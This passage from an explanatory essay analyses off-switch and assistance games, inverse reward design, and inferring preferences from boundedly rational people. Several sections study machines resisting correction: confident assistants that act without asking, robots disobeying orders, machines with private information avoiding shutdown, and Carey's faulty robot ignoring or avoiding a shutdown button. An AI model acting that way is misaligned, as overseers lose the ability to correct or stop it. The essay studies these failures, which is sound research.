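People sometimes make the wrong decision. Suppose that Alice does so with probability e, however much is at stake. She then approves a good booking with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

(1 − e) × 18 − e × 8 = 18 − 26e

Booking at once is still worth 10, so deferring is better only when e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. In general, deferring is better when e is below min(G, B)/(G + B).

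Asking can also have a cost c, such as the time that Alice spends reading the message. If she never errs, asking pays only while c is below 8. If she errs with probability e, the limit falls to 8 − 26e, which is 5.4 when she is wrong one time in ten. The same calculations for the more confident Rob give much lower limits:

| Range of U | Acting at once | Deferring, no errors | Deferring pays while e is below | Asking pays while c is below |
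|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% | 0.5 |

Neth derived the 1.2 percent limit. He argues that even if a higher error rate may seem too pessimistic, a machine that is confident enough will act without asking at any rate above zero. He expects advanced machines to allow for some errors, since people can be misheard and may lie or deceive themselves about what they want. He concludes that a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences will not necessarily defer to them.

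The value of deferring to a person depends heavily on which errors that person makes. In the noisy version of the game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With β = 10, Alice approves a booking worth 10 about 73 percent of the time and one worth 30 about 95 percent of the time. Over the range of values from −40 to 60, she is wrong in about 14 percent of cases, and deferring is worth about 16.5. If she were wrong equally often regardless of the stakes, with the same overall error rate, deferring would be worth only about 14.4.

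A machine can be right to override a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But the same calculation also justifies overriding an adult when the machine's confidence is misplaced, and whether it is misplaced depends on the probabilities the machine started with.

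Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still choose freely, listening could not lower his expected score. But deferring means doing what she says. With an error rate of 2 percent and U between −10 and 90, deferring is worth about 39.7, while listening and then booking regardless is worth 40. A machine in this position would let people give their views but ignore them, which Neth calls "cold comfort". The off-switch result is therefore less similar to the value of free information than the usual comparison suggests.

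The result has other limits. The inequality compares expected values, and Neth points out that a machine with a different decision rule, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst case, may prefer not to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. They find that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person may then avoid being switched off. This makes sense, because a person who lacks a relevant fact may block something they would have approved had they known it.

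### Reading a written objective as evidence

A machine that is uncertain about people's preferences still has to decide how to use the rewards that designers write for it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the machine treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one. They compared this with how people interpret speech. Somebody who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

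Their main assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. In symbols, the probability of a written reward, given the intended one, is proportional to

exp(β × S)

S is the average score, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. In the machine's model, β represents how good the designer is at this task. If β is zero, the written reward carries no information about the intended one. The machine uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible intended reward from the written one. In one approximation, it computes the behaviour that the written reward would produce in training, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

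Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and trains it where there is only grass and dirt. The written reward has no term for lava. An intended reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence for one over the other. A machine that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless, while one that uses inverse reward design remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the reward.

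Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the route through the lava saves ten steps, each worth 1, and crossing it is equally likely to be worth −50, 0 or 50. The average value of crossing is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route for an expected gain of 10. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because it could lose 40 on the short route. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined inverse reward design with risk-averse planning.

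Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the combination in 2017 in a small simulated grid called Lavaland, where lava appeared only after training. The designer's features included one for lava in only two of the four versions. In the others, the robot had to work from its raw observations. In some tests, two sensor readings that had always agreed in training disagreed, so some cells looked like grass on one and like the target on the other. In the paper's examples, a robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava and went to the ambiguous cells. The robot with the new method went around the lava and headed for a target on which both readings agreed. They reported that their approach substantially outperformed the literal one. This early demonstration used toy problems and does not show that the method would work for a complicated reward in an open environment.

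Inverse reward design can also handle designers who deliberately give a machine a goal that differs from their own. Such a goal can help a limited machine, as the bonus for visiting new cells did in the five-cell corridor. Inverse reward design treats the bonus only as evidence that the behaviour it produced in training was good, whereas a machine that took the bonus literally would conclude that the designer values having every cell visited. But the machine needs an accurate model of how it behaves when given that reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes that the set of rewards the designer could have chosen is known, and requires a prior probability for each possible intended reward.

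### The 1995 definition with a person in the environment

The assistance game does not include the machine M. Each player's strategy can be any function of what that player has seen, no matter how long it takes to compute. The machine's best strategy is therefore a form of perfect rationality, with the same defect that led Russell and Subramanian to bounded optimality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve that problem with exponentially less computation, but neither result puts a limit on M.

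Bounded optimality can supply the limit if the person becomes part of the environment. This takes four steps:

1. For each value of θ, define an environment E_θ whose state includes the outside world, the person and θ itself, which never changes. The transition rule includes the human model, which determines what a person with preferences θ does in each situation.
2. Let the machine's percepts include the person's actions but not θ.
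3. Let U score whole histories, as before. Because θ is part of every state, U can give the same events a different score for each value of θ.
4. Give each θ a probability p(θ).

The value of a program l on the machine M is then

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(θ) × U(effects(Agent(l, M), E_θ))

and the bounded-optimal program is again the one in L_M with the highest value. If θ can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum.

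The 1995 definition already permits all of this. Russell and Subramanian's U depends on the environment's full state, including any parts that a "perceptual filter" hides from the machine, and the designer can assign probabilities to a set of environments. They described deterministic environments for simplicity but said the definitions extend to random ones, which allows for people who sometimes choose at random. For tasks made up of episodes, they divided the state into a part that determines what happens next and a "value part" that determines the score. The parameter θ affects both, because it influences what the person does and how to score the result.

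They had also already studied one kind of uncertainty about U. They treat a deadline mainly as a constraint on U, so a mail sorter that can't predict when the next letter will arrive has incomplete information about U. The signal that announces the letter gives it evidence about U at run-time. But in 1995 only the timing was uncertain, and the designer had already decided which bin was correct.

Game theorists do something similar when the players are unsure of the rules. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) applies this approach by having "Nature" draw U from a known distribution before the machine moves. The hotel example then becomes a very small problem in bounded optimality. If M can run only three programs, one that books (value 10), one that switches off (0) and one that defers (18), the deferring program is bounded-optimal. If Alice is wrong more than 31 percent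 of the time, the program that books without asking is bounded-optimal instead, so the definition favours deference only when deferring has the highest value.

### What the machine adds

The earlier example of an uncertain rule shows that including M changes when it is worth asking what people want. Rule r₃ takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. Rule r₄ takes 9 seconds, and its quality is 0.9 or −1 with equal probability, depending on what people want. The deadline is 10 seconds. A designer who must choose in advance picks r₃ and gets 0.7. A program that learns what people want in time can use r₄ when it is good and r₃ when it isn't, for an average of 0.8.

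The best program sends the question and starts r₄ immediately, without waiting for the answer. If the answer is favourable, it finishes r₄ after 9 seconds. Otherwise it abandons r₄ and starts r₃, which needs 7 seconds, so the answer has to arrive within the first 3 seconds. If the person takes longer than that, asking is no better than running r₃ alone.

On a machine twice as fast, both rules together take 8 seconds, so the program can run both and hold the results until the person answers, which can be as late as the deadline. Faster hardware therefore gives the person more time to think, provided the program uses the extra speed to wait. In the example with a fixed faulty score, by contrast, it allowed the harmful rule to finish. The simple programs for which Russell and Subramanian proved their theorems run a fixed list of rules and cannot change course after an answer, but the general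 definition of bounded optimality covers any program that M can run.

A written reward also fits the definition. The machine receives it as a percept at the start, and the designer who wrote it is one of the people in the environment. But the definition averages over θ, so it does not imply the risk-averse planning used in Lavaland. A designer who wants such caution has to put it into the probabilities or U.

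Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to earlier models that treat the person as part of the environment because these models leave out the person's reason to teach. In the office example, the designer may specify an environment in which the person always makes their two favourite items, and the best program for it gives an average total of 69. Reaching about 69.3 requires the person to change strategy as well. E_θ can include a person who teaches, but the designer then has to predict how people will respond to the finished machine. Alternatively, the designer could choose the program and the person's strategy together, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair, but they admit that nobody can program people to follow their half of it.

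### Does the new model reject the old one?

The first paper on assistance games describes a robot that "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", although Russell's descriptions of the new model can suggest that it does away with objectives. The same paper ends by advising designers to build machines that provably arrive at the right purpose over time, rather than giving them a particular one. In the lecture slides *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell writes that a robot with an objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, and that the answer is a robot that "isn't given an objective".

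These statements are consistent if they refer to different functions. The designer writes down a fixed objective, as a function of the history and θ, before the machine starts. The machine never sees θ, so it doesn't know the objective as a function of the history alone. The restated definition still selects the program with the highest expected score, but it no longer assumes that the machine knows how to rank the outcomes it can bring about.

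The probabilities p(θ) are part of the definition, and the bounded-optimal program may contain nothing that looks like a belief about θ. If the best program for the hotel problem is a single instruction to ask Alice first, that program satisfies the definition. The second principle therefore describes the designer's problem at least as much as the contents of the machine.

Learning changes more. In the 1995 account, each training example comes with the utility obtained in it. In an assistance game, the score depends on θ, which the machine doesn't know, so it has to infer how well it did from what people do. Theorem 7 then applies only if somebody who knows θ scores the examples.

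Formally, the new model and the old one can express the same problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call uncertainty about the objective a "useful generalization" of the classical picture of rational agents. If p(θ) gives all its weight to a single value, the restated definition reduces to the familiar case with a known score. But the restated definition is also an instance of the 1995 one, in which the environment includes a hidden variable and a person whose behaviour depends on it. Russell's objection is to how designers have used the old model, writing down a single ranking of outcomes and leaving the people affected out of the environment.

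The designer no longer has to choose the correct θ, but must instead supply the probabilities p(θ), the human model and the function U that defines what each θ means. A program can be bounded-optimal for those choices and still serve people badly, so the gap between written and intended scores can return through them.

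## Can preferences be inferred from people whose own computation is limited?

In an assistance game, a machine learns what people want only from what they do, so its conclusions depend on its model of how people behave. Suppose a chess player takes an undefended knight and so allows a forced checkmate five moves later. A machine that models people as perfect planners must conclude that this player wanted to lose, since a perfect planner who wanted to win would have left the knight alone. People often make such mistakes. As Russell points out, we can't maximize utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny, simple and fully visible part of the world.

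Now suppose the machine models the player as looking only two moves ahead. At that depth the knight looks free. Say that a player who wants to win takes it 90 percent of the time, a player who wants to lose takes it 10 percent of the time, and the machine starts out 99 percent sure that this player wants to win. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the capture is

(0.99 × 0.9) / (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999

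With this human model, the losing move is slight evidence that the player wants to win.

Researchers usually compromise with the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Mistakes that lose a lot of value are then rarer than mistakes that lose little, as they were for the error-prone Alice in the off-switch game. This adds errors to a person who has no limit on computation. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the model leaves out how hard it is to find out what an action is worth. Overlooking a checkmate one move away and overlooking one ten moves away both turn a win into a loss, so the model makes them equally likely. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related point that a person who fit the model perfectly would need perfect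 estimates of the value of every action.

### Mistakes as the output of a good program

Bounded optimality offers another model of human behavior. Russell says that many people now reinterpret evidence of human irrationality as bounded optimality. "If you make enough assumptions", he says, you can show that people's so-called mistakes come from a program that is very well designed for the limits of human hardware. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths is more confident in an essay published by Edge. He describes human cognition as "finely tuned" to make the most of limited resources, and suggests that researchers who find people irrational may be comparing them to the wrong standard.

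Cognitive scientists have developed a similar approach called resource-rational analysis. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it, the approach includes a penalty for thinking in the agent's utility function, and some recent AI alignment proposals have adopted it.

In the notation of the 1995 paper, let M_H be the person's brain, treated as a machine, and let **E**_H be the range of situations its program is suited to. The hypothesis is that a person with preferences θ runs

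l_θ = argmax V_θ(l, M_H, **E**_H), over all programs l that M_H can run

where V_θ scores outcomes by θ. The person then behaves as Agent(l_θ, M_H), and a machine that observes this behaviour can reason backwards:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ p(θ) × P(behaviour | θ)

The 1995 definition of bounded optimality now applies to both the machine and the person it serves. A designer supplies the machine's hardware, environments and objective, but somebody has to work out what these are for the person.

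Russell is cautious about the hypothesis. In the same interview, he says that much of what people do results from evolutionary accident, and that nobody should assume the human brain couldn't be configured better.

### One behaviour, many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how people plan. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. All of the person's biases and limits are part of the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole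 policy and how the world works, so that a shortage of data can't explain any difficulty in inferring p and R.

In a two-choice example, Alice is playing poker and can call or fold. Let R be 1 for calling and −1 for folding, and suppose her reward is either R or its negative, −R. Only four planners are possible:

| Planner | What Alice does if her reward is R | What she does if it is −R |
|---|---|---|
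| Picks the best action | Call | Fold |
| Picks the worst action | Fold | Call |
| Always calls | Call | Call |
| Always folds | Fold | Fold |

Alice's call rules out four of the eight combinations, and the remaining four are evenly split between R and −R. An observer who thought all eight equally likely has learned nothing about what she wants. If the observer had instead put 90 percent on the first planner and 10 percent on the second, they would now be 90 percent sure of R, but only because of that assumption.

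More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is trivial, since one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. They combine this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

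Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. They prove that two sorts of wrong answer do well on this measure:

- **Reversed pairs.** Take any compatible pair, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour is the same, and the description is only slightly longer or shorter. A perfect maximizer of R thus becomes a perfect minimizer of −R.
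- **Empty pairs.** One planner ignores a reward of zero and simply follows π. Another maximizes a reward that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Neither needs much more than a description of π, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than that, because every compatible pair produces π.

Both proofs assume a programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the empty pairs. A general preference for planners that need little computation therefore doesn't solve the problem either.

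They conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complicated than the empty ones, and they support this by pointing to the intricacy of human biases and people's disagreements about what is rational. Even without this conjecture, the reversed pairs show that an observer cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

People infer each other's preferences every day and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a machine needs them too, because it can't learn them from observation alone.

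### Assuming a particular limit

Several methods assume that people err in particular ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes people's choices inconsistent over time. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about $3.44 to $3.23, so a person who plans to wait for the $110 will switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

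In one study, simulated agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. A naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer route. From a few walks, a program jointly infers the agent's preferences, its beliefs, how much it discounts the future and how randomly it acts. In one test, the agent ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, because the detour made sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. A program that did not allow for inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the detour to noise.

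Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, of whom 27 (54 percent) chose the cafe, a result that chance could easily produce. In another experiment, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation, which is better evidence that people reason this way. Neither experiment shows that the inferred preferences are correct, since they were compared with other people's guesses.

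In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model limited computation more directly. Their simulated agent searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly drawn limit on search, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. The observer keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends them with each new action, and drops those that no longer fit. In one maze, the agent uses up a key on the nearest door and can no longer reach the gem it wants, but the observer still identifies the right gem.

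They compared this with a Boltzmann baseline, and with a version of the baseline that knew in advance which states to concentrate its computation on. The figures show how often each method ranked the true goal first halfway through the agent's actions:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Boltzmann baseline | Baseline with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 56% | 42% | 44% |
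| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Block words | 5 | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The plain baseline did badly largely because it could not finish computing what a perfect planner would do, so the last column is the fairer comparison. By three-quarters of the way through, the baseline with advance knowledge was ahead on all four tasks. The limited planner's main advantages are that it makes good guesses early and doesn't need advance knowledge.

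Much of the test data came from the same planner that the method assumes. With data from five real people, the method found the right goal 79 percent of the time with gems and 73 percent with block words. In block words, accuracy fell to 43 percent when the simulated agents used a cruder rule for judging their progress. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the observer a short list of goals, such as getting one of three gems, and no goal was the reverse of another. The observer therefore never had to infer whether the agent wanted gems or wanted to avoid them. A later version of the planner, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), generates possible goals from observed actions instead of starting with a list.

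Jacob and colleagues infer the limit itself. They model a person as running an algorithm that has a usable answer whenever it stops, and they estimate how long each person lets it run. They tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Source of the data | Accuracy with inferred running time | Accuracy of the rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting steps in a maze | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Identifying which colour a speaker means | People | 84.0% | 83.9% |
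| Predicting chess moves | People | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The large gain came from agents that Jacob and colleagues had built to match their model. With real people, the two models were almost equally accurate. When the researchers grouped the colour games by difficulty instead of by the players' skill, the new model was slightly less accurate than the other, at 82.7 percent against 83.5.

In chess, the estimated running times rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. Jacob and colleagues did not specify which groups should think for longer, so these estimates probably measure something real about the players. But the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win. The experiment therefore shows that one can estimate a person's computational limits when their goal is known, whereas in an assistance game one must infer the goal too.

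Other work assumes different limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with limited memory, which earlier work had mostly neglected. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people who can't tell which of two options is better when the options are too close in value, as may happen to a chess player short of time. If such a person has to choose, their answer is partly random. Letting them say they can't compare the options gives the machine better information.

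### How wrong can the inference be?

When inferring people's preferences, using the wrong model of how they choose can cause more error than their irrationality does. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this by simulating people with various irrationalities and inferring their rewards, first with the correct human model and then with a Boltzmann one. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between the irrationalities did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

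Some errors in a machine's model of a person are harmless. If the person is half as consistent as the machine assumes, the machine infers rewards that are all half their true size, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But a bias that the model omits can greatly distort the inferred rewards even if it barely changes behaviour. Suppose the Boltzmann model with β = 1 is correct and a person chooses A over B 99.9 percent of the time. The inferred difference in value is ln(999), or about 6.9. If a slight bias raises the rate to 99.9999 percent, a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point, the inferred difference doubles to about 13.8. It grows without limit as the rate approaches 100 percent.

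Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases, if chosen by an adversary, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model of human psychology leads to better inferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), however, conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

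How much an error in the model matters depends on which part is wrong. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the model of a perfect planner tolerates no errors. The Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds, but not even a slight error about how actions change the world or how the person discounts the future. Suppose a person who discounts by 5 percent per step is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward 100 steps later. The later reward must be worth about 169 before discounting, but a machine that assumes a discount of 1 percent per step would infer about 2.7.

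A good fit to behaviour doesn't show that a model of how people choose is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the noisy-rational model can fit any policy in which every action has some chance of occurring, given a suitable reward. If people don't choose as the model assumes, the inferred reward may not be their own. Designers could therefore collect enough data to predict behaviour perfectly and still get the preferences wrong.

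Even with the right model, the inferred reward remains somewhat ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one can give every state an arbitrary number, add that number to the reward for acting in the state, and subtract the discounted number of the next state. Over a long sequence, the additions and subtractions cancel, so behaviour stays the same. If the rules of the world change, they may no longer cancel, and a machine that acts on the inferred reward could go wrong.

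*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for people who are slightly mistaken about their objective. If a single reward close to the true one explains what a person does in every environment, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the person does, apart from the usual error from limited data. People with limited computation may not meet this condition. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but chooses the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. The best route to the orange star is equally long in both cases, so no single reward explains both choices unless the model of the person includes the difficulty of the search.

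People who are still learning pose a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose average loss shrinks to zero with experience. Observing such a person is not generally enough to infer all of their preferences, because someone who has learned to avoid the bad options may not show which of those options is worst.

### Does bounded optimality settle the ambiguity?

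If the observer knows M_H and **E**_H, the assumption of bounded optimality excludes the reversed pairs. A program that scored highest on both R and −R would have both the highest and the lowest R of any program the brain could run, which is possible only if every program scores the same. So if folding would score differently from calling, a bounded-optimal person who calls can't be a minimizer.

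But if M_H is unknown, the reversal returns in another form. The chess player who took the knight may be a shallow planner who wants to win or a deep planner who wants to lose, each running a good program for a different brain. In the extreme case, where a brain can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal for every reward, so its behavior is compatible with any reward, as it is for the planner that ignores the reward.

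Beliefs about the environment have the same effect. In the full version of Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence. She might call because she wants money and, judging by the cards, expects to win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her expect to lose. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though the rewards are exact opposites.

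Observing easier decisions can help. If the chess player has a checkmate in one move, the shallow planner who wants to win will take it, while the deep planner who wants to lose will not. This assumes that the player's goal and limits stay the same from one position to the next, which is a more modest assumption than perfect rationality, and evidence from outside the game can support it. Psychologists can measure memory and reaction times, and the running times that Jacob and colleagues inferred matched the time players had. Replacing assumptions about rationality with assumptions about hardware is therefore progress, because hardware is easier to investigate.

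The assumption that people's programs are good for their own goals is harder to justify. If evolution produced those programs, the score they are best for may be reproductive success. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection to explaining biases as good solutions in an ancestral environment, since human goals certainly differ from what evolution selects for. Sorg and colleagues' worm-eating agents show how the two can differ, because the limited agents that did best by their designer's goal pursued a different one. A machine that treated people as bounded-optimal and inferred their score might end up promoting their reproductive success instead of their own goals.

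Learning during a person's lifetime might fit the program to their own goals instead, but the observer still has to decide which goals count. Economists face a similar choice when several combinations of preference and limited attention explain the same purchases. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) selects the explanation closest to rational choice. Other things being equal, this favors explanations in which people notice more of their options. The rule is sensible, but the purchases don't support it over any other.

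Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Their method would treat the undiscounted value of quitting as the person's real preference and the smoking as a lapse. Another observer could say the person prefers to smoke but dislikes being a smoker. Both accounts fit everything the person does and says, and measuring the smoker's memory or speed of thought would not show which is correct.

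## What must the designer still get right?

Even with a perfect model of how people behave, the designer of an assistance game must also supply a prior, p(θ), and a score, U. The prior gives each possible set of preferences a probability before the machine has observed anyone. In choosing U, the designer decides what each θ means, whose preferences count, and whether preferences are the right thing to serve at all. Bounded optimality takes the prior and the score as given, just as it took the fixed objective as given in 1995.

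### A value that the machine has ruled out

Suppose Rob, the digital assistant from the off-switch game, believes a hotel booking is worth between 5 and 60 to Alice, with every value in that range equally likely. The booking is actually worth −20 to her because she has promised to stay with a friend. Rob expects a value of 32.5 from booking at once. He expects the same from asking Alice first if she is perfectly reliable, because he is sure she would say yes. If she would wrongly say no with probability e, he expects only 32.5 × (1 − e) from asking. Rob therefore has no reason to ask, and if he books at once, Alice loses 20.

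Alice can't correct this by objecting. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the evidence given that value, so a value with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever she does. If Rob thinks that Alice errs at a fixed rate, her objection is equally likely at every value he considers possible, so it doesn't change his beliefs. Under the noisy model with β = 10, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, one objection lowers his estimate from 32.5 to about 16. More objections push it towards 5 but never below, so he keeps booking.

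Suppose that Rob's prior puts 1 percent on −20 and spreads the other 99 percent over the old range. If he thinks that Alice errs 5 percent of the time, he still won't ask her, because asking is worthwhile only if her error rate is below about 0.6 percent. But if she objects without being asked, the probability of −20 rises to 16 percent, and a second, independent objection raises it to 78 percent. Booking is then worth about −8.7 on average, so Rob stops. People can therefore correct an overconfident prior if they can object before the harm becomes permanent.

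Including the true preferences in the prior doesn't guarantee that the machine will identify them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses pairs of goals in which every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival. For example, Alice wants tea, and the rival hypothesis is that she likes tea and coffee equally. If the two are initially equally likely, seeing her choose tea raises the probability of the true goal only to two thirds, even if the machine assumes that she never errs. Seeing her choose tea again would raise it further. But if both goals had the same best actions, her choices would never distinguish them.

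### Should a machine follow an order it thinks is wrong?

A designer may unknowingly give some preferences zero probability by building a machine that cannot express them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a model where a person orders an action at each step and a robot decides whether to follow the order. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its measurable features, and θ is the set of weights. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order.

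If the robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of θ never does worse in expectation than obeying every order, and it does better unless the person always gives the best order. The robot can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to gain. It obeys less as it learns. In a simulation with ten actions and ten features, obedience fell until the robot followed only the orders that were best. Error-prone people eventually gained the most, but they waited longer for the gain because their orders carried less information.

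The result changes if the model of preferences is missing a feature. Milli and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be pictured as a car with slow, medium and fast speeds. The car's model of preferences contains only a weight on speed, so fast is best if the weight is positive and slow is best if it is negative. A passenger may order the medium speed because slow would make them late and fast frightens them. The car can only treat this order as a mistake, so it will never follow it.

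In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still gained the full advantage eventually. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore err toward including extra features. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends this concern to machines that modify themselves. Such a machine might discard an internal distinction that doesn't help it earn reward, and so lose the ability to represent consent or deception. It would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise. The paper does not claim to have confirmed this theoretical possibility in deployed systems.

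Milli and colleagues also considered a simpler robot that ignores the prior and uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Misjudging how error-prone the person is only rescales this robot's weights, so its actions stay the same. The same mistake can change the theoretically optimal robot's actions, because the assumed error rate affects how it balances the orders against its prior.

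The simpler robot also follows the first order it receives, as long as some set of weights could make that order best. The researchers used this property to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led to the same action. If the estimated actions often differ from the orders, features are probably missing, and the robot obeys from then on. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

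### When the fault is in the reward itself

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) used the same model but let the robot's reward function contain a programming error. CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and a machine is usually called corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down.

In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases the robot has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, so the risky action appears to be worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. If the person always gives the right order, the expected result is

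0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

The faulty robot has the right prior over θ and may learn θ perfectly. But it is wrong about what θ means, which is part of U in the restated 1995 definition. Learning more about the person does not correct this mistake.

Carey then tried several ways of adding a shutdown order. "Hard-coded" means that the machine always obeys the order if it can receive it.

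| Set-up | What the faulty machine does | Expected result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The machine may ignore the order | Ignores it | Always negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | Can reach 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the machine can avoid the button | Avoids it | Always negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working machine | 0 |
| Compensation for shutdown, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Can be positive |
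| Compensation for shutdown, and avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids it | Always negative |

The last two rows use a method called utility indifference, which gives the machine whatever it would have expected to receive without the shutdown. In these examples, whether the method works depends on a trivial loss or gain that the designer may not know about.

These numbers show that the failure is possible, but not that it is likely. If q is the probability of a sign error, the game without a shutdown order is worth 1.5 − 25.5q, which is positive when q is below about 6 percent. Carey notes that a wrong prior would have the same effect as a sign error, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites the result to show that a machine can resist correction if its designer misspecifies its uncertainty about the reward.

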